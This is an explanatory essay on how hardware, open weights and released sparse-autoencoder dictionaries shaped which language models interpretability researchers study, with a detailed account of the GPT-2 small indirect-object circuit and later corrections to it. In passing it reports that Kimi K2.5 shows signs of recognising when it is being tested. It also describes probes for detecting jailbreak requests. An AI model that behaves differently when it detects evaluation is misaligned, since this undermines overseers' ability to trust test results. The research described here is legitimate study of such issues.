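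The service had eight GPUs with 48 GB each. Its three main models were a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama, which ran on five GPUs, an 8-billion-parameter one, which ran on two, and GPT-2 small, which ran on the last. GPT-2 small needs only about half a percent of a GPU's 48 GB, but the software couldn't put two models on the same GPU. Heithoff and colleagues say that all three models were used extensively. They had selected participants partly for their need for heavy computing, yet GPT-2 small was still one of the main models.

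Tools for the largest models currently support fewer kinds of experiment. *vLLM-Lens* describes running three lie detectors on 371 samples from Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes. Its developers wanted to study models of this size partly because other researchers had found signs that Kimi K2.5 recognises when it is being tested, and had not found them in smaller models. The tool reads and edits only the residual stream, which is enough for probing or steering a model. Researchers who want to trace a circuit through individual heads have to extend it or use a slower tool.

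### When open weights are not enough

Better hardware and software don't give researchers access to a model's weights if its developer keeps them private. Anthropic's researchers have an internal tool, Garcon, for examining the company's own models, but outsiders have no equivalent. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) assess which kinds of research each degree of access permits in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* They conclude that a closed model is enough to show that some system can perform a task, but answer "No" on whether it is enough for mechanistic interpretability.

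Closed models also cause problems for studies that look only at behaviour. A developer can change a closed model without notice or withdraw it. On one test of recognising prime numbers, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions, and the GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available to check. A chat product may also add hidden instructions, filters or web search, so outsiders can't tell whether a behaviour comes from the language model or from these additions. Downloaded weights solve both problems, because the file stays the same and the model runs without the additions.

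Michaelov and colleagues say that open weights are only "sometimes" sufficient for mechanistic work. With Llama's weights, a researcher can look for an induction head in the finished model. Finding out when the head formed requires checkpoints, and finding out which documents contributed to it requires the training data. Repeated runs with different seeds can show whether the head was an accident of one run. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI) and SmolLM (from Hugging Face) as the most open models available, since their developers also publish data, training code and checkpoints. One of the paper's ten authors works at EleutherAI, which built Pythia, but anyone can check the classification against what each developer has released.

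Researchers who need checkpoints can now use OLMo instead of Pythia. An open model may still lack convenient software, however. Dumas's 2025 list of tested architectures included GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, but not OLMo.

Working with checkpoints also takes more storage and computation. At two bytes per parameter, all 154 checkpoints of Pythia 410M take up about 126 GB, while those of Pythia 12B take up 3.7 terabytes. Repeating an experiment at every checkpoint multiplies the computation by 154, so a researcher who chooses Pythia for its training history has a strong incentive to choose one of its smaller sizes.

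## How did released dictionaries steer the choice of model?

Ready-made dictionaries help explain why Gemma 2 became one of the standard models while Mistral's models did not. Both families had versions that fit on one GPU, and TransformerLens supported both, so hardware and software don't explain the difference. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2. Researchers who wanted to work with features could download one and start the same day. Without such a collection, they would have had to train the dictionaries first.

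### What it takes to train a dictionary

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the encoder and decoder of a sparse autoencoder as two equations:

*z* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub> *h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*ĥ* = *W*<sub>dec</sub> *z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

Here *h* is an activation with *n* entries, *ĥ* is its reconstruction, and *z* has one entry for each of the *M* features. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature. The function σ makes *z* sparse. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which zeroes any entry below a threshold learned separately for each feature. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps the *K* largest entries and zeroes the rest.

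Each of the two matrices contains *n* × *M* numbers, so a dictionary has about 2*nM* parameters, plus relatively few biases and thresholds. Gemma 2 9B has a width of 3,584, so for one site in one layer, a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 117 million parameters, and one of 131,072 features has about 940 million. Covering the residual stream at all 42 layers with the larger size takes 39.5 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the language model has.

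A dictionary's matrices generally work only with the model it was trained on. An encoder built for 3,584 numbers can't accept an activation from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096. Even when two models have the same width, the same direction generally means different things in each. The main exception is a model's instruction-tuned version. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) applied dictionaries for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to the instruction-tuned one and found no significant loss of quality except at the last layer.

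The training data takes up far more space than the finished dictionary. At four bytes per number, one activation from Gemma 2 9B occupies about 14 kilobytes. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their wider dictionaries on 8 billion tokens, so the activations for one site in one layer take up about 115 terabytes. They stored about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) in all to avoid generating the activations again for every dictionary.

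Training one dictionary with 131,072 features on 8 billion tokens would take about a day, since eight of Google's TPU v3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. But the main release contains more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different levels of sparsity, and the whole project used more than 20% of the computing that went into training GPT-3. GPT-3 had about fifteen times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model and was trained on a similar amount of text, so the project used roughly three times the computing needed to train that Pythia model.

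A university group can therefore train dictionaries for a layer or two, but would struggle to cover every layer, which circuit analysis usually requires. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained its own dictionaries for only selected layers of two small Qwen3 models, mostly with the software's default settings, four months before Qwen's developers released a collection.

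### The releases, from GPT-2 small to Qwen

GPT-2 small was also an early subject for released dictionaries. In February 2024 Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher, released twelve for it, one per layer. According to their download page, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, each has about 25,000 features, which by the formula above means about 38 million parameters, and was trained on 300 million tokens. Bloom didn't need to store all the activations, because the training code kept a buffer of about 500,000, or 1.5 gigabytes, and refilled it during training.

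Other sets of features soon followed. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, a report from a mentoring programme for new researchers, presented one for the attention layers. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists five releases for GPT-2 small between February and July 2024, including one from OpenAI. Neuronpedia added two more sets for the model in November 2026, nearly eight years after OpenAI released it.

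Gemma Scope brought the same kind of work to more capable models. It covered the 2B and 9B models completely, but only three layers of the 27B model. Two months later, researchers at Fudan University and two Shanghai laboratories, not Meta, released Llama Scope. It has 256 dictionaries, all for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 172 billion parameters in total. The researchers hoped to spare others from repeating the training and to give the field a "common language". Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained larger dictionaries, with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for GPT-4, but outsiders couldn't run those models.

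Circuit tracing narrowed the choice further because it requires a transcoder at every layer, and Lieberum and colleagues had trained a full set only for Gemma 2 2B. Researchers replace each MLP with a transcoder and hold the attention patterns fixed. This makes the direct effect of one feature on a later one linear, so they can calculate it. When Anthropic released an open-source circuit-tracing library in May 2025, its first examples used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

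Google DeepMind released a second collection, for Gemma 3, in December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. According to the company's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), it stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first collection, and trained over one trillion parameters.

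*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also describes cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from a single layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so one feature can represent a concept that would otherwise appear separately in several layers. The decoder needs a block of parameters for each pairing of a layer read with a layer written to, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples its size. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models, so the collection's best tools for tracing circuits are available only for its least capable models.

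Collections for Qwen models followed in 2026. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models, with two dictionaries per layer, or 544 in total. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added dictionaries for the instruction-tuned versions of three Qwen3 models, but only for some layers of the largest, Qwen3 8B. There are also small releases for other families, such as the *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, which has one dictionary for each of the 30 layers of a Hugging Face model about the size of GPT-2 small.

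| Collection | Released | Language models | What the dictionaries cover | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's GPT-2 set | February 2024 | GPT-2 small | Residual stream | 24,576 |
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; transcoders for 2B | 16,384 to about 1 million |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; transcoders | 32,768 or 131,072 |
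| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; transcoders; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B | 16,384 to about 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B | Residual stream | About 32,000 to 131,000 |

### Neuronpedia and SAELens

A downloaded dictionary is two large matrices with no labels. Neuronpedia makes it usable by showing the passages that activate each feature. Visitors can also search for features by topic and use them to steer a model from the browser. SAELens, an open-source library maintained by Bloom and David Chanin, loads released dictionaries into a researcher's own code and can train new ones.

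These tools work with the software that researchers already used. For Bloom's first dictionary, Neuronpedia lists the location by its TransformerLens name, "blocks.0.hook_resid_pre". A researcher can find a feature on the website and edit it in an experiment without working out where it belongs in the model.

Teaching material also follows the released dictionaries. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says in a footnote that the ARENA course will replace the 2024 dictionaries with the new ones, which moves those exercises from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. However, Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the demonstration page for the new dictionaries, advises newcomers to begin with the demonstration for the original Gemma Scope, which uses Gemma 2.

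The large laboratories often used the same models in their published work, although they had stronger ones. OpenAI released dictionaries for GPT-2 small, Anthropic demonstrated circuit tracing on Gemma 2 2B, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran experiments on Gemma 2 9B with its own dictionaries. This gave outside researchers who wanted to build on the work a good reason to use those models too.

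Nobody appears to have measured how many researchers chose a model for its dictionaries, though individual papers are consistent with their having done so. For instance, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) came out five months after Gemma Scope 2, the dictionaries for Gemma 3, and uses them to study what further training changes inside a model. But Gemma 3 is also a fairly capable family with sizes that suit most budgets, so some researchers might have picked it anyway.

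### When many papers share one dictionary

If twenty papers use the same dictionary, a flaw in it can affect all twenty. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems, because none of them used a different dictionary to check the result.

Some flaws come from the training text. Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on several kinds of writing and found that it did worst on Europarl, the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. A researcher studying how Gemma 2 represents other languages could therefore mistake a gap in the dictionary for a gap in the model.

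Other flaws come from the training method. In feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one in some cases where both should apply. A feature for words that start with L may not activate on "lion", for example, because the feature for "lion" already encodes the first letter. Anyone who relied on the general feature would conclude that the model had not detected the L. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 with a technique that reduces absorption, but the problem still affects papers based on the first collection.

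Ordinary programming errors spread in the same way. The day after Bloom published the GPT-2 dictionaries, a reader found a mistake in the code meant to revive features that had stopped activating. Bloom investigated and reported in an update to *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* that the dictionaries were still quite good. The public release had made the mistake easy to catch.

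The choice of random seed had a more serious effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that Google DeepMind told them it had started every Gemma Scope dictionary from the same seed. Other researchers had found that Gemma Scope features matched well between neighbouring layers. Paulo and Belrose think that result probably depended on the shared seed. Dictionaries with the same starting directions may end up with similar features in similar places, whatever the language model does.

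A quality score can also mislead everyone who relies on it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) re-examines 44 dictionaries from the Gemma, Llama and GPT-2 releases, along with six from Qwen-Scope. The usual score is the share of variation in the activations that a dictionary fails to reproduce, and a few extremely large values can distort it. Excluding those values raised the measured error by 5.6% for each of four Gemma Scope dictionaries at the same layer, although they differed in size and sparsity. The distortion is small here, but comparing the four with one another would not have revealed it.

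### How much changes with another seed?

Paulo and Belrose tested how much a dictionary depends on its random starting parameters. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same activations from Pythia 160M, in the same order, and changed only the seed. An algorithm then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions.

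They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Matches that close are very unlikely to occur by chance. When He and colleagues placed 32,768 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, no two had a similarity above 0.09.

Only 42% of the features were shared between the dictionaries. For dictionaries of 131,072 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of features unique to one dictionary. When nine were trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

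Many of the unmatched features were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in the other dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had only that other dictionary might have concluded that the model had no feature for such citations. A concept's absence from a released dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

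Paulo and Belrose also found that older autoencoders, which use the L1 penalty to encourage sparsity, agreed more across seeds than TopK ones. Larger dictionaries agreed less, and longer training increased agreement. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, and that researchers shouldn't treat it as the complete list of features the model uses.

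Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a larger scale in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 TopK dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable (recurring in at least 95% of runs) and about 10% were unstable (recurring in 5% or fewer). These numbers are much more reassuring than 30%, but they come from a small model and dictionaries of only 16,384 features. Paulo and Belrose had already found that smaller dictionaries agree more.

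The unstable features also contributed less to the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of features and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. To make the comparison fair, they removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features activate less often. Removing the stable features still worsened the reconstruction far more. The unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

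They offer a geometric explanation for much of the instability. Suppose a model represents several related concepts within a flat plane in its activation space. Two dictionaries may both capture the plane but have axes at different angles, so their individual features don't match even though they describe the same region. The regions spanned by unstable features were indeed similar from one run to the next. They also built artificial data with some features confined to a plane. Those features reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others almost always did. This makes the explanation plausible for GPT-2, although it doesn't show that every unstable feature arises this way.

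### Fixes and their costs

The simplest fix is to go back to the older L1 autoencoders. In the GPT-2 tests, 0.3% of their features were unstable, but they reproduced only 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK dictionaries of similar sparsity. JumpReLU dictionaries, the type in both Gemma Scope collections, were between the two in stability, with 3.4% of features unstable, and reproduced 88% of the variation.

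Gerasimov and colleagues reduced instability another way. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones that recurred most often and briefly trained the result. The new dictionary was nearly as accurate as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. But the method requires training several dictionaries to get one. For a collection the size of Gemma Scope, even five runs would use about as much computing as training GPT-3 did.

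More training data helps up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the dictionaries trained on 25 or 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference.

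This result affects how much researchers need the big collections. If they only want a dictionary that reconstructs activations well, they can train one on a tenth of the usual data for whichever model they like. If they want to make claims about particular features, Ghosh and colleagues recommend retraining the dictionary and checking that those features reappear.

Released collections rarely make that check easy. McDougall and colleagues included extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2, but only at selected layers and for one combination of dictionary size and sparsity. A researcher using any other combination still has to train the second dictionary.

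### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

Even a perfectly stable dictionary might not be very useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemma Scope on the practical task of detecting harmful requests to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests contained jailbreaks, phrases designed to get around a model's safety training, and the final test used jailbreaks the detectors hadn't seen.

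A linear probe trained directly on the activations was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier limited to about 20 dictionary features fit the training examples but did clearly worse on the new ones, and a classifier limited to a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

After this and similar results from other groups, the team deprioritised basic research on sparse autoencoders in 2025 and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It still considers them useful for exploring unexpected behaviour, and released Gemma Scope 2 for others to use that way. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), by the team's leader, describes a broader move towards methods that researchers can test on practical tasks.

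If other researchers do the same, dictionaries will have less influence on which models they study. A linear probe needs labelled examples and access to activations, so researchers can train one with little compute on any open-weight model their hardware can run. Researchers who still want dictionaries will depend on whoever pays for the next collection. Without a successor to Gemma Scope 2, they could stay with Gemma 3 long after better models appear, much as circuit researchers stayed with GPT-2 small. They could also move to Qwen, whose developers have reason to keep training dictionaries because they use them to improve their models. For instance, the Qwen Team found and suppressed a feature that made Chinese text appear in answers to English prompts.

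## What is gained when many researchers study the same model?

A flaw in a shared dictionary can mislead everyone who uses it, but groups that study the same network on the same task can also check each other's claims component by component and find flaws that a single study would miss. Researchers have been doing this with the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small since 2022, and their work is the best argument for concentrating on a few models.

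Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They generated prompts like this from 15 sentence templates, with random names, places and objects. One simple way to get the right answer is to list the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. They found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that together do roughly this.

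The measure of success was the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". It averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

### How the heads produce "Mary"

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Ordinary activation patching affects every later component that reads from the patched head, so they developed a narrower test, path patching, which changes only what one head passes to a chosen destination along paths that avoid other heads. The replacement values came from prompts with three different names, so that no name stood out as the answer.

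The researchers found three heads that directly raise the score of "Mary" and called them name mover heads. They are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero. At the final "to", they put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary". To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

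A name mover would copy "John" just as well, so something has to direct it to "Mary". Using path patching, the researchers found four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here "John"). These heads attend mostly to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries, which help determine where the name movers attend. When the researchers patched all four, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

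The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. The researchers separated the two by patching in outputs from prompts that reversed one signal and kept the other. The results roughly followed

logit difference ≈ 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*

where *p* is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and *t* is 1 for the original name, −1 for the other name and 0 for an unrelated one. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity. With both signals reversed, the model prefers "John" about as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

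S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so earlier heads must supply its position. Duplicate token heads do this by attending from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads find the position using the information that a previous token head writes at "went", as in the "Dursley" example. In that example, the induction head predicted the next token, but here its output indicates the position of the first "John".

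| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Locate the first "John" from the second |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Locate the first "John" through the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
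| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

The simple procedure gives no reason to expect the last two classes. Wang and colleagues guess that the negative name movers hedge the model's predictions, which lowers its loss when it is wrong. They found the backup heads by accident, when they disabled all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had started doing the same job.

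The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which the researchers kept running while testing the circuit. When they disabled every MLP except the first, the model preferred "John", so the 26 heads can't do the task alone.

### Three tests of the circuit

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name prompts. This removes information about which name repeats but keeps the general grammar of the sentence.

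The first test, faithfulness, compares the circuit's performance with the full model's. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 lower, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. This is a weak test, because a smaller circuit with 13 of the heads, and none of the negative or backup ones, had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's.

Completeness is stricter. The researchers removed the same set of heads *K* from the circuit *C* and from the model *M*, and compared the logit differences *F* that remained:

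incompleteness = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

If the circuit includes everything the model uses, the gap between the two should be small for any set *K* of removed heads. The gap was small when heads were removed at random or a whole class at a time, but a search for the most damaging sets found gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The published circuit therefore fails the hardest of the paper's tests, as the paper acknowledges.

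The third test, minimality, checks whether every head is needed. For each of the 26 heads, the researchers looked for a situation in which removing it changed the result, and in each case the change was at least 1% of the original logit difference.

### A known answer for automated methods

Finding the circuit by hand took a lot of work, and researchers soon tried to automate the search. They needed a case where they already knew roughly what a good method should find.

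*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used IOI for this purpose, along with several other tasks. Its algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and tests each connection in turn by replacing its value with one from a different prompt and measuring how far the resulting probabilities are from the full model's. If the distance grows by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

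In the IOI run that Conmy and colleagues illustrate, every head that ACDC kept was one of the 26 in the published circuit. Over a range of thresholds, ACDC also separated the published connections from the rest better than the two older methods they compared it with.

Because the answer was already known, researchers could also see what ACDC missed. When they set it to preserve the logit difference, it missed the negative name movers, since deleting a head that lowers the right answer's logit does not reduce that difference. When they used the full set of probabilities instead, it found these heads only at very small thresholds. On an unstudied task, they would have had no way to notice that such heads were missing.

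Conmy and colleagues caution that their "ground truth" is not fully reliable, because people assembled it by hand and reported gaps in it. They therefore also tested ACDC on tiny transformers that other researchers had built to run a known program. The correct answer is certain for these transformers, but they are much less like real language models.

The IOI circuit is also useful for testing theories. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes an account of why models seem to repair themselves after researchers disable a component. The evidence came from four much larger models, and the team had chosen the components itself, so it could have picked ones that suited the theory. The team therefore added a test on the IOI circuit, where other people had settled each head's role years earlier. By then, later work had also identified head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, as a "copy-suppression"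 head, which lowers the scores of words that already appear in the prompt.

### The same heads, seen through a dictionary

A list of heads shows where information moves but reveals little about what that information is. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders on GPT-2 small and traced the IOI task through their features. They report strong agreement with the earlier work. They match ten heads to the name mover, S-inhibition, induction and previous token types, and seven of the ten are on Wang and colleagues' list.

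Ge and colleagues also found a distinction that the head-level account had missed. Wang and colleagues had treated prompts that begin "When Mary and John" and prompts that begin "When John and Mary" as one task. The two orders use much the same heads but completely different features. When "Mary" comes second, a feature marks it as a name that follows "and", and later features pick out a name of that kind. When "Mary" comes first, the model relies on a feature for the likely main topic of the text.

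This analysis uses one example of each order, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that it might not apply to other inputs. The agreement on heads is stronger evidence because they used a different method to reach it.

### What happens when "Mary" appears twice

The simple procedure discards repeated names, so Wang and colleagues predicted that the model would do worse when both names repeat. They added a sentence that mentions "Mary" again, such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then preferred "John" on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, it did so on 0.4%.

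The circuit predicted that the model would do worse but didn't explain why the model was still right most of the time. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on prompts of this kind and got surprising results.

| Prompt | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
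| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | (none added) |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

When the prompt contained "Mary" three times, the circuit's average logit difference was more than twice that of the model it was meant to explain.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit. The published circuit lets the duplicate token heads receive information only at the second "John", because no other name repeats in the original prompts. In the new prompts "Mary" repeats too, but isolating the circuit blocks that signal. The S-inhibition heads then receive information only about "John", and the circuit gets the answer right for a reason that doesn't apply in the full model.

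The researchers then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. These circuits needed all 26 of the original heads and no others, with 10 extra connections when "Mary" appears twice and 20 when it appears three times. They recovered about 77% of the model's logit difference. The list of heads therefore generalised well to the new prompts, but the three-step procedure did not. How the model chooses between two repeated names is still only partly understood, though head 2.2 seems to contribute by favouring whichever name comes first.

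### Why reported accuracies differ

Reports differ on how often GPT-2 small gets IOI right. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, while Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, report 79.7%. They used different prompts, but the gap is probably due mainly to how they scored the answers.

Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write and checked whether its first word was "Mary". Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 40%, "Mary" 35% and "John" 1%. It passes the first test but fails the second. Such cases could be common, since Wang and colleagues found that the right name had an average probability of only 49%. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their 79.7% as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the results aren't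 comparable.

The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which John gives Mary "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Repeating the experiment with newly generated prompts gave similar results. Researchers had assumed that the object made no difference, but an average over several objects can hide very uneven performance.

Using Bloom's GPT-2 dictionary, they found that the feature most strongly associated with failure was one for cryptographic keys. Removing the feature didn't help (accuracy on those prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%), and it was the top feature in only one of five sets of prompts. Both results are evidence against the explanation that the model fails because it confuses two meanings of "keys". They don't report which words the model produced instead of the right name. It may often have continued with a word like "the", in which case many of these failures have little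 to do with choosing between Mary and John.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied errors in that narrower sense. They ran 100,000 prompts and found 884 on which the model preferred the wrong name. The published circuit almost always matched the model when the model was right, but it made the same mistake on only 15.2% of those 884 prompts. On the rest it gave the correct answer, which is a failure if the circuit is meant to explain what the model does. Circuits from three automated methods also failed to reproduce most of the mistakes, matching between 11.4% and 41.7% of them.

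Average scores had hidden this because errors are so rare that a circuit can miss all of them and still agree with the model 99% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then restored some of the omitted activity by adding heads at 63 positions in the prompt. On new prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, and lost less than half a percentage point of agreement on correct answers. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

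Many of the restored errors depended on the object. When the researchers replaced what the added heads took from the object word with information about "snack", the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of 137 prompts. Much of this effect passed through the S-inhibition heads. The object word can therefore influence which name the model outputs, which the original account doesn't allow for. This might also contribute to the trouble with "the keys", although nobody has tested that.

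### Flies, worms and one copy of GPT-2

Wang and colleagues compare the detailed study of one task in one model to the use of model organisms in biology. They argue that such a study can reveal phenomena that are likely to occur more widely, just as discoveries in one species can matter for others.

Fruit flies, roundworms and mice became so productive for research partly because they are easy to breed, and partly because laboratories could share strains and build on each other's findings. Stock centres keep tens of thousands of fly strains with known mutations and send them to any laboratory that asks. Inbred mice are nearly identical genetically, so two groups in different countries can run an experiment on almost the same animal. Researchers have traced the ancestry of every cell in the roundworm *C. elegans* and mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of the hermaphrodite. Anyone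 who finds out what one of those neurons does can add the result to an existing map.

GPT-2 small gives researchers much of what a standard laboratory organism gives biologists. Researchers can all use exact copies of the published weights, while biologists share a strain whose members are only nearly identical. TransformerLens provides common tools, and the 26 named attention heads serve as a map. When Nainani and colleagues wrote about head 8.6, readers could look up what earlier papers had found about it.

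The comparison also shows a limitation, because a strain has many members, while all the IOI papers above study a single trained network, which is more like one animal. Researchers have only begun to look beyond that network. For example, *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examines five retrained copies, and *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) includes Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

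### Few circuits, and narrow ones

*Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, an essay from around the end of 2024 by a researcher leaving the field, complains that "IOI remains the most interesting circuit we've found in any language model." It argues that if the methods worked, researchers would by then have mapped many interesting circuits in open models with 7 billion parameters. It also questions whether such low-level mechanisms will ever reveal much about a model's goals or beliefs.

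The record is only slightly better than the essay suggests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) collects six published analyses that describe what each part of a circuit does. One covers 64 heads in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that track which box each object is in. Four of the other five cover GPT-2 models on tasks such as completing an acronym or choosing a later year. Circuit tracing has since made new circuits quicker to produce, but each one typically covers a single prompt.

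Wang and colleagues would reply that a narrow focus makes the detail possible, and there is some evidence for this. They noticed the backup heads only because they knew the circuit well enough to be surprised when it still worked without its name mover heads. Researchers have since studied this kind of self-repair in much larger models. That doesn't answer the worry about goals and beliefs, which no study of IOI could settle.

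The later corrections are a better argument for concentration. The original paper was unusually careful, yet it took other groups several years to find that name order changes the features involved, that the isolated circuit can outperform the full model, and that the circuit misses most of the model's errors. If everyone had moved on to new tasks in 2022, the field would have found more circuits but known less about how far to trust them. Circuits that only one group has examined probably have similar gaps.

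### Methods fitted to one circuit

A widely used test can also shape the methods it is meant to judge. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of thirteen algorithms for finding circuits. It reports tests of six across GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, but has so far validated the other seven only on the IOI task in GPT-2 small.

Part of the reason is convenience, since most of these algorithms need pairs of prompts that differ in just the right way, and such pairs are freely available for IOI. Seth and colleagues say the difficulty of making them for other data has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks.

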